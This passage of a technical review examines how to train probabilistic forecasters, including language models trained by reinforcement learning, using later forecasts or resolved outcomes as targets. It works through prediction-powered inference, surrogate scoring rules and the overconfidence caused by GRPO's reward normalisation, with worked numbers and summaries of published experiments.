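Another method leaves each later forecast unchanged and corrects the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few laboratory measurements. To estimate an average outcome, the method adds the average prediction over the large unmeasured set to the average of y − q, the outcome minus the prediction, over the small measured set. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, because the second term cancels the bias of the first in expectation.

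Suppose 100 questions like the running example have resolved, another 1,000 have only later forecasts, and those forecasts run 0.05 too high. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(y − q)/100 + Var(q)/1,000 = 0.13/100 + 0.08/1,000 = 0.00138.

The 100 outcomes alone would give a variance of 0.0021. Adding the later forecasts narrows the 95 percent confidence interval from ±0.090 to ±0.073, the same width that 152 outcomes alone would give. The gain is modest for 1,000 extra questions because the correction still depends on 100 noisy outcomes, and more later forecasts can't reduce the variance below 0.0013. The gain is larger when the later forecaster knows more. On the last day before resolution, when r is 0.02 or 0.98, the variance falls to about 0.0004.

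Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate worse than using outcomes alone, since Var(y − q) can exceed Var(y). Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, written here as k. In terms of training losses, their objective is

(loss against y, resolved) + k · [(loss against q, unresolved) − (loss against q, resolved)],

where each term is an average over the questions named. If the two sets of questions are alike apart from having resolved, the bracket averages zero, so the objective is unbiased for every k. Setting k to 0 ignores the later forecasts, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. They choose k from the data to minimise the variance.

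For estimating an average, the best value works out to

k = Cov(q, y) / (Var(q) · (1 + n/N)),

with n resolved and N unresolved questions. It is 0.91 for the forecaster who runs 0.05 too high, and hardly improves on k = 1. For the forecaster who doubles her log-odds, it is 0.66, and lowers the variance from 0.00157 to 0.00137. Despite its similar role, k differs from the weight w in a mixed target. A mixed target accepts some bias in return for less variance, whereas k affects only the variance.

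Correcting the loss also corrects errors that vary with the model's inputs, as well as the overall average. In logistic regression, the correction to the gradient is the average of (y − q) times each input. If one input records whether a question is about politics or sports, a market whose forecasts are too high on politics and too low on sports gets a separate correction for each.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their objective is convex for logistic regression and similar models when k is between 0 and 1, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural networks need more care. With cross-entropy and k = 1, a resolved question with y = 1 and q = 0.7 contributes −0.3z to the loss, where z is the model's log-odds. This falls without limit as z rises, and the same happens for any k above 0. Similar unresolved questions limit z if the model treats them alike, but a network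 that can memorise individual questions could push its forecasts on resolved ones to 0 or 1. Using each resolved question only once, or estimating the correction separately with a simple model, would reduce this risk.

The correction also assumes that the later forecaster hasn't learned from the resolved questions' outcomes. If she has, q will be unusually close to y on those questions, and the correction will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) addresses the case in which the same small set of labels has to both train the predictor and correct it. Its method was consistently more powerful than reserving some labels for training, and its confidence intervals varied less. When a language model supplies its own later forecasts, a simple precaution is to take each q from a copy of the model that never trained on that question.

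### Undoing known error rates

Sometimes the available label is a 0 or 1 that may be wrong, such as the answer from a model that searches for the outcome. Write z for this label, e₁ for the probability that it misses an event that happened, and e₀ for the probability that it reports one that didn't. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to change any proper score S so that these errors cancel on average:

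R(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀) · S(p, 1) − e₁ · S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁) · S(p, 0) − e₀ · S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If the event happened, the label is 1 with probability 1 − e₁ and 0 with probability e₁. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities and adding them cancels the S(p, 0) terms and leaves S(p, 1). The same calculation for an event that didn't happen leaves S(p, 0).

Since the weighted average is linear in the target, this amounts to training on a new target,

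(z − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

For a search model that misses 10 percent of events and wrongly reports 5 percent of non-events, the targets are 1.12 for a "yes" and −0.06 for a "no". When the true probability is 0.3, the model reports "yes" 30.5 percent of the time, and the targets average 0.3. Their variance is 0.29, compared with 0.21 for correct outcomes, so one label from the model is worth about 0.7 correct outcomes. As e₀ + e₁ approaches 1, the label becomes uninformative and the variance grows without limit. Under cross-entropy, targets above 1 or below 0 also have the memorisation problem described for the prediction-powered loss.

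The guarantee requires the label's errors to be independent of the early forecaster's information, given the outcome. This is plausible if a search model makes mistakes at random, but less plausible if it makes more mistakes on obscure topics.

The method extends to later forecasts by using two averages of q, one for when the event happened and one for when it didn't. For the forecaster who has lost the early evidence, these are 0.82 and 0.18. Her forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 after reading the news become targets of 1.125 and −0.125. On questions with a true probability of 0.2, her original forecasts average 0.308 and the new targets average exactly 0.2. But the new targets have a variance of 0.30, nearly twice the variance of resolved outcomes, 0.16. Combining her forecasts with the early evidence, as in the recalibration above, also gives unbiased targets, with a variance of 0.085.

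A surrogate target can never be less noisy than the outcome, because it equals the outcome on average and any error in the label adds variance. Its advantage is that it may be available before the question resolves. It is unsuitable for a good later forecaster, who uses the early information and so violates the independence condition. Applying it to the error-free forecasts in the running example would turn 0.1 and 0.7 into −0.22 and 1.35, and raise the label variance from 0.08 to 0.55.

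Liu and colleagues also estimate the error rates without outcomes, by comparing several people's forecasts on many similar questions. This assumes that the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, and that someone knows whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen. Forecasters who read the same newspapers would violate the first assumption. A developer who has some resolved questions can estimate the error rates directly.

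### Questions that resolve early

All these repairs use resolved questions to learn about unresolved ones, and the two can differ systematically. For example, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can usually resolve only "yes" before its deadline.

Suppose 1,000 questions like the running example share a deadline that hasn't passed. About 300 of the events will happen, and 150 already have, all after the date of the later forecast, so the developer has 150 outcomes, all equal to 1. Even a later forecaster who makes no errors gave these events an average probability of only 0.57, so y − q averages 0.43. Adding 0.43 to the targets as a correction would teach the model to answer 0.73 instead of 0.3.

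The error is harder to notice in a mixed dataset. If another 1,000 such questions have passed their deadline and all resolved, the average of y − q over all 1,150 resolved questions is about 0.06. This would look like a small bias in the later forecasts, and the developer might correct for it.

The methods above don't protect against this. The basic version of prediction-powered inference assumes that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend it to some differences between them, but here the outcome itself determines whether the label is missing. Weighting the resolved questions can't help when no question could have resolved "no" yet.

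A partial solution is to keep every question whose deadline has passed, whenever it resolved, and leave out the 150 early results. But the remaining questions have shorter deadlines than the ones still open, and biases can change with time to resolution, as they do on Kalshi. A correction learned from questions that took three months may be wrong for questions that take ten years. Questions with unclear resolution criteria may never enter the resolved set.

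### Testing a later forecast

A developer can test whether q is an unbiased target by regressing y − q on the early forecast, the topic, the time to resolution and anything else in the early information. If E[q | early information] = m, nothing the early forecaster knows should predict y − q, so all the coefficients, including the constant, should differ from zero only by chance.

Regressing y − q on the early forecast catches errors that a calibration check misses. For the calibrated forecaster who always answers 0.5, y − q averages −0.3 on questions with a true probability of 0.2 and +0.3 on those with 0.8, so the slope is 1. For the forecaster who reads the news but has lost the early evidence, the slope is 0.36. The forecaster whose answers are off by a random 0.2 passes this test, as she should, but she would fail a calibration check, which regresses y − q on q instead.

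The test needs many resolved questions to detect small biases. A constant bias of 0.05 takes about 208 questions to reach two standard errors, and a bias of 0.01 takes about 5,200. Testing 20 topics separately would produce about one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level, so it is worth confirming any apparent bias on new questions before correcting it.

Another test, which can begin before anything resolves, uses Augenblick and Rabin's equality between the expected squared revision and the expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a single revision from p to q, multiplying out gives

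(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

Among questions with the same early forecast p, the average gap between movement and uncertainty reduction is therefore 1 − 2p times the average of q − p, where q is the later forecast. The gap tests whether the later forecasts average to p, but not whether either forecast is right.

The next table applies the test to four later forecasters in the running example, with a correct early forecast of 0.3. The last two columns treat the outcome as a final revision.

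| Later forecaster | Movement, early to late | Uncertainty reduction, early to late | Movement, late to outcome | Uncertainty reduction, late to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 0.05 too high | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.148 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.052 |
| Log-odds halved | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.205 |

The forecaster who doubles her log-odds nearly passes the early stage, because her forecasts average 0.290, close to 0.3. Her error shows clearly only in the final stage, to resolution, where there is almost three times as much movement as her stated uncertainty allows. About 44 resolved questions would be enough to detect this. The final stage tests calibration, so a large gap there need not mean much damage to the early forecast. This forecaster's errors hardly affect the early forecast when the news is large, while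 the forecaster who runs 0.05 too high does more damage but shows a much smaller gap.

Combining the two stages can hide an error. For the forecaster who runs 0.05 too high, the gaps at the two stages have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving total movement at 0.215 and total uncertainty reduction at 0.210. Training also weakens the test, because once the early forecast matches the average of the later ones, the early-stage gap is zero for all four forecasters, whatever their errors.

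The formula gives a gap of zero whenever p = 0.5, so forecasts that start at 0.5 and always rise to 0.75 would pass the test even though the rise is predictable. Multiplying q − p by a different function of the early information gives a different test. A plain average of q − p, for example, would catch this case.

Random noise in the early forecast has the opposite effect and makes good forecasts fail the test. Noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected gap. If a language model's early answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap grows by 0.02, the same increase that a bias of 0.05 in the later forecast causes at p = 0.3. Averaging several answers before running the test reduces this increase.

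In an earlier draft of their paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts. More than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events moved their forecasts 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Reporting noise would have to be implausibly large to explain this. An algorithm's win probabilities during baseball games moved slightly too little. Movement in the prices of sports events on the betting exchange Betfair nearly matched the fall in uncertainty, but only after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like transaction noise. They also note that someone who updates correctly, but with the wrong model of how events unfold, will pass the test if the record stops before the outcome. Adding the outcome to the end of each record exposes many of these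 cases.

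## Language-model forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

A language model forecaster usually writes out some reasoning and then states a probability as text. The model picks each word at random from a distribution, so a developer can't differentiate the score through the text in the way the earlier gradient formulas require. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model write several answers to the same question, scoring the probability at the end of each one with a program, and training the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

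Reinforcement learning can train language-model forecasters against either later forecasts or resolved outcomes. One common step in these methods can undo the guarantee of a proper scoring rule, and the problem is worse with outcomes than with later forecasts. This makes some of the evidence on which target works better hard to interpret.

### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, between 4 and 32 in the studies below. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

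Leave out the division for the moment. With the Brier score, a forecast pᵢ earns a reward of −(pᵢ − q)² against the target q. If a is the average forecast in the group and b is the average squared forecast, the advantage is

2q(pᵢ − a) − (pᵢ² − b).

Expanding the square also produces a −q² term, but it is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the average removes it. Any part of the reward that doesn't depend on the forecast cancels in the same way. The weighted average and the divergence therefore give the same result, since they differ only by the entropy of q.

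The advantage is linear in the target, so an unbiased later forecast gives the same expected update as the outcome, as with an ordinary gradient. Because the group average includes the answer's own reward, the expected advantage in a group of G answers shrinks to (G − 1)/G of its true value, or three-quarters for four answers. This has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

If every answer in a group gives the same probability, all the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, however wrong the forecast is.

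### What the division does

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every question about the same influence on training, but it removes information that a proper score depends on. Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the model's two answers forecast 0.05 and 0.30. With two answers, the division turns the better reward into +1 and the worse into −1, no matter how far apart they were.

A forecast of 0.05 scores better than 0.30 if the event doesn't happen and worse if it does. Its advantage is therefore +1 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in the other 30 percent, for an average of +0.4, so training makes this wrong forecast more likely. The later forecasts of the running example also favour 0.05, because bad news arrives two times in three and moves the target to 0.1, which is closer to 0.05 than to 0.30. Only a target that is always 0.3 favours the right forecast of 0.30.

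| Target | Average advantage of 0.05, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved outcome | +0.40 | −0.031 |
| Later forecast of 0.1 or 0.7 | +0.33 | −0.031 |
| Exactly 0.3 every time | −1.00 | −0.031 |

Without the division, 0.30 comes out ahead by the same amount in all three cases. The forecast of 0.05 usually scores better, but its advantage is only 0.044 when the event doesn't happen, compared with −0.206 when it does. The division makes these two numbers equal in size, so only how often each forecast scores better matters.

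Once the division is gone, each later forecast is again worth about 2.6 outcomes for telling the two answers apart.

The bias doesn't depend on having only two answers. Every proper score has a slope of w(p)(p − y), so when the forecasts in a group lie close together around p, their rewards spread out in proportion to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. Dividing by that spread gives too much weight to the outcome that the model already expects. The update then points toward a probability whose odds are

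m/(1 − m) × p/(1 − p),

the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the model has already found the right answer of 0.3, training treats the true probability as 0.155, the result of doubling the log-odds of 0.3. Once the forecast has fallen to 0.155, the apparent target is 0.073, and after that 0.033. Nothing stops the drift before zero. For an event with a true probability above one half, the drift goes to 1.

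Training against a later forecast limits the damage from this division. When the group's forecasts are closer to each other than to the target, the division preserves only whether the target is above or below the current forecast. Training then moves the forecast toward the median of the targets, as it does under absolute error. In the running example, the forecast would settle near 0.1, compared with 0 when training on outcomes. If the target never varies for a given question, its median and mean are the same, so the division doesn't move the optimum.

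Ranking answers has the same weakness as dividing with a group of two. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model writes pairs of forecasts on resolved Polymarket questions. A program ranks the forecast closer to the outcome first, so 5 percent ranks above 10 percent if the event didn't happen, and the developers fine-tune the model on the ranked pairs. The ranking doesn't record how much better the higher-ranked forecast was, so for events with a true probability of 30 percent, a forecast of 5 percent ranks above one of 30 percent seven times in ten. The method still improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 7 to 10 percent, both over the original models and over copies trained on randomised outcomes. A model can evidently learn something about which events are likely from rankings, even if they push its probabilities too far towards 0 or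 100 percent.

### Evidence that the division causes overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) ran the clearest test in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, drew a true probability for each category at random, and trained a minimal model to choose a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The reward was the log score against the sampled outcomes. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 0.01 for every category whose true probability was below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group fixed this.

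They repeated the comparison with the language model Qwen3-4B and data from real biological experiments. The model was given a gene's name and forecast whether reducing that gene's activity would strongly affect a given set of other genes. As checks, they also used two algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a learned prediction of the reward.

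| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | AUROC | Calibration error, gene data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four methods put about the same share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent: 75 percent on the artificial data and 67 or 68 percent on the gene data. A developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem. AUROC fell, however, because a model that answers only 0.01 or 0.99 cannot rank a 60 percent event below a 90 percent one.

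The problem also develops during training. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the expected advantages for a model whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99 and found almost no bias, because the rewards then vary about equally under either outcome. The bias appeared once the forecasts clustered around the true probability, and grew as they moved beyond it. They found the same pattern for the Brier score and suspected that it holds for all strictly proper scores, but didn't prove it. The odds formula above supports their conjecture for smooth scores, at least when the forecasts in a group are close together.

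Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. In large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing each answer's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get if that answer were correct, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. This can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability between answers. They trained the same model with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made forecasts too sharp and worsened both scores, but the share of correct top choices stayed roughly the same.

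#### Removing it in practice

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, ran into the problem with real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Polymarket questions, using the Brier score against outcomes. Under standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of its forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One answer included the line "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The share of forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent fell to 7.9 percent when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and only subtracted the mean.

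Dropping the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence or break off into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations, which made both problems less common when they scaled training up to 110,000 questions. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and doesn't divide. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, the ReMax model had the best Brier score and calibration.

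A developer who wants rewards on a standard scale could divide the rewards for all questions by the same fixed number. This changes only the effective learning rate, because the number doesn't depend on how any question turned out.

### Levy's experiments

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, comes closest to comparing probabilities with outcomes as training targets for a language model. The thesis includes an artificial test with known probabilities, a run on market prices and a less successful run on real outcomes.

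#### Arithmetic answers as probabilities

The artificial test used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Levy kept the problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of an event, so an answer of 40 meant a 40 percent chance. Levy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways.

| Training target | Share of answers exactly right |
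|---|---|
| The true answer, such as 40 | about 0.75 |
| 0 or 100, drawn at random with the true probability | about 0.65 |
| None, with a reward only for the correct format | about 0.675 |

The 0.65 for random outcomes is an average over several runs with different draws, which had a standard deviation of 0.025. The true answer was therefore a better target by about four standard deviations. Levy concludes that noise in outcomes is usually harmful, since the model did worse with random outcomes than with no information about the answers. The evidence for this second claim is much weaker, because the gap between 0.65 and 0.675 is only one standard deviation.

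Noise may not be the main reason for the poor result. Levy used GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation, which is harmless when the target is the true answer but not when it is a random outcome. Suppose the right answer is 40 percent and a group contains the answers 40 and 20. The outcome is 0 in 60 percent of cases, and 20 then scores better. With the division, 20 has an average advantage of +0.2, so training would teach the model bad arithmetic even with unlimited data. Without the division, 40 would have the higher average advantage. Levy's groups were larger, but the bias has the same direction.

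The test also gives the probability target an advantage that no later forecast has. The target is the true answer, m, so it has no label variance, whereas a random outcome has a variance of between 0.19 and 0.25 for these problems. A later forecast's variance lies somewhere in between, because the forecast changes with the news. In the discussion, Levy says that having the true probabilities allows training to go "orders of magnitude faster", but the experiment compares accuracy after 512 examples and doesn't measure how many outcomes would be needed to reach the same accuracy.

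#### Market prices as targets

For real events, Levy took the 512 yes-or-no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket and used each market's current price as the target. The model read the question, the resolution rules and a short news summary written by another language model with web access. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast and the price. Levy trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, twice each, in a single pass over the questions and used the last 128 questions as the test set. The next table shows the cross-entropy, where lower is better.

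| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 ± 0.023 | 0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.975 ± 0.035 | 0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.995 ± 0.148 | 0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 ± 0.10 | not trained |

Answering 50 percent to every question would give a loss of 0.693, whatever the prices were. All three untrained models had higher losses than that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, had an only slightly lower one. After training, each small model's average loss was well below Claude's. Training on probabilities can work with a few hundred questions, and it took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

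The 7-billion-parameter result is hard to interpret because the reported figures seem inconsistent. Two runs with a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.275 would have ended at about 0.21 and 0.60, and the second of these barely beats Claude. But Levy says in the text that all runs levelled off between about 0.30 and 0.48. Either way, the larger models ended up no better than the smaller ones. Levy thinks the summaries held them back. For example, a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July had a price of 0.006, but the summary wrongly reported that violations had already settled the question as "yes", and the trained model answered 100. With longer summaries, the small models improved somewhat and Claude improved much more.

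#### What the price experiment leaves open

The prices came from the same moment as the news summaries, so no news arrived between forecast and target. The experiment is therefore closer to distilling the market's forecasts than to training on later ones. Because the price is fixed for each question, dividing by the standard deviation shouldn't have moved the optimum. Pairing a month-old summary with today's price would have tested training on a later forecast, but the division would then have moved the optimum.

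Levy scored the models against Polymarket's prices rather than outcomes. If those prices were too high on some topic, a model that learned the error would score better than one that didn't. Cross-entropy also includes the entropy of the prices, which the thesis doesn't report. A market at 10 percent has an entropy of 0.325, so a loss of 0.305 could mean that the model almost matched the market, or that most prices were near 0 or 100 percent and the model differed more from them.

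Levy also capped the loss on any question at 5, because forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent can have an infinite cross-entropy. The cap does not change which forecast is best for a fixed price, but it affects every average in the table. With a cap of 10, a model that sometimes answers 100 percent when the market price is near zero, as in the ceasefire example, would have scored much worse. Part of the improvement may have come from learning not to give such answers.

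In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that 4 of the 512 short summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, and calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. That limit assumes an average over all 512 questions, but the comparison with Claude used only the last 128. If all four summaries were among those, the limit would be 0.156, which is still smaller than the gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 in the table. Levy also regrets not separating the training and test questions by date.

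According to the same note, some of the experiments came before Bereket and Leskovec's paper, but the later ones kept the division too, which weakens the outcome-based results. The problem affects both the arithmetic test and an attempt to train on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. In that attempt, the models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and they consistently ended up answering 50 percent to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes. The division probably isn't the whole explanation, since it normally pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1, not toward the middle. But the run also differed from the price experiment in its questions and in how the model got its information, so comparing the two doesn't show which target is better.

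### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Other developers have since trained language models on resolved outcomes with much better results. Their results, shown in the next table, appear to weaken Levy's argument that earlier attempts failed to beat larger untrained models because the outcomes were noisy. All of these systems compare answers within groups, and those whose descriptions specify the calculation subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation.

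| Model | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | Brier | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | Brier | 965 generated from news | 0.186 | 0.165 |
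| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | Brier | 256 from prediction markets | 0.200 | 0.171 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the test questions differ in difficulty. In every row, training on outcomes alone produced an improvement of 0.02 to 0.07, in one case with only about a thousand training questions.

The first row is the model that Turtel and colleagues trained without the division. Their best forecasts, which averaged seven answers from the ReMax version, had a Brier score of 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price at the same moment scored 0.151. Training on prices would not necessarily have closed the gap to the market, because the model received only a set of news headlines, and a target can't supply information that is missing from the prompt. The model's forecasts also seem to have contained information that the market price lacked. In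 a simulation, using them to place a one-share bet against the market on every test question made a profit of $52, after allowing a cent per trade for costs, compared with $39 for o1. Forecasts that matched prices exactly would have given no reason to bet, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend training on prices only alongside outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.054 for the model in the table, 0.062 for the ReMax average and 0.043 for the market. These differences are small, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the market's Brier score would show an error of nearly 0.03 by chance on 1,265 questions sorted into ten groups.

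The Qwen3-32B rows come from *Future-as-Label*. Turtel and colleagues built the training set from news published between July 2024 and January 2025 and used a separate language model to look up the outcomes. The trained model wrote four answers to each question. On the Metaculus questions, it scored 0.179 (lower is better), while Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size that did not receive this training, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original Qwen3-32B barely improved its score, to 0.239, so the trained model's gain didn't come from averaging out randomness.

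#### Does the choice of score matter?

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) compares five strictly proper scores as rewards, using the same model, data and number of training steps for each. The five are the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two scores from the beta family. In that family, the developer chooses where to concentrate the weight w(p). Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near one half.

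| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The log and Brier scores gave almost the same accuracy. Most conditions had only one training run, and when the researchers repeated these two with three random seeds, small differences in overall accuracy depended on the seed. The poor result for Beta(8,8) is easier to explain, because its weight at a forecast of 0.05 is about a hundred-thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so a model that wrongly answers 0.05 gets almost no correction. Only 27 percent of the training events happened, so low forecasts must have been common.

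Models with similar scores can also make different kinds of error. In a statistical model that separates bias, information and random noise, more of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from better use of information, and more of the log-trained model's came from less noise. This difference was consistent across the three seeds. It could matter to a developer choosing a model to supply later forecasts. Averaging several answers removes much of the noise, so a noisier model with more information might supply better targets.

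Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, the public recipe in the last row of the table of outcome-trained systems, shows how much results can vary within a single run. The Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.200 to 0.174 after 64 steps, worsened to 0.193 by step 96, and was 0.171 at step 112. A larger model, GLM-5.3, went from 0.205 to 0.153 with similar swings. For comparison, always forecasting the share of "yes" outcomes in the training set would score 0.229. A developer comparing two kinds of target could easily mistake one of these swings for a real difference between them.

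#### Several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, comes closest in structure to a chain of forecasts. It trains GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves. On each date, the archive contains only material published by then. The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 event-date pairs, nearly four per event. The reward for every forecast is based on the final outcome, so later forecasts never serve as targets for earlier ones.

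The Brier scores here are higher than in the earlier tables because they add the squared errors over all the options, and many of the questions have more than two. On 230 held-out events, the score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of events where the top choice was correct rose from 41.6 to 50.5 percent. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would score 0.771. On a separate set of 343 questions, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

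Training on several dates per event helped, even though the extra dates add no new outcomes and all forecasts of one event share a single label and its noise. A version trained on one date per event, with the same number of answers per training step, reached only 0.668 on the held-out events. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution and 0.017 for those made within three days of it. Training on intermediate states without changing the target may therefore provide some of the benefit that TD learning gets from them.

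Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from better searching and how much from better judgment. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model was forecasting. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. A less noisy target should help most directly with that skill.

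Training on outcomes doesn't guarantee improvement in a new setting. OpenForecaster, the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trains a model on articles that a program has already collected. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, then let the model search for itself. The trained model ran fewer searches than the untrained one, and its score on the held-out events worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. On the other question set, its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

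### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same language model on the same questions twice, once with later forecasts as targets and once with resolved outcomes. Levy's arithmetic test compares true probabilities with outcomes, but the division makes its results for outcomes unreliable. The price experiment has no outcome-trained counterpart on the same markets. Comparing it with the outcome-trained systems would mean comparing a loss against prices with Brier scores against events, across different models and questions.

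Bereket and Leskovec considered training on estimated probabilities instead of sampled outcomes, but cautioned that good estimates may not exist in advance and that a model that learns to match them has less opportunity to become more precise than they are. The second concern is weaker when the targets are later forecasts, because these include news that the early forecaster lacks, but it still applies to any bias in the later forecasts.

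Some of the data needed to compare later prices with outcomes as training targets already exist. The Thinking Machines recipe uses a dataset in which some markets appear at several dates, each with its price and the news at the time. The recipe keeps only the earliest snapshot of each market and leaves out the prices. A developer could train two models on the early news, one with the later price as the target and the other with the outcome, and score both models' forecasts of new events against what happens. But the dataset has only 1,200 snapshots for 869 events, so few events can have a usable later price. AlphaBet's event dates would allow a similar test with the model's own later forecasts as targets instead of market prices.

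Such a test would have to leave out the division in both runs and use several random seeds and a large set of test questions. On the 1,265 questions that Turtel and colleagues used, the difference of 0.011 between their best model and o1 was significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, and the difference between two targets could well be smaller.
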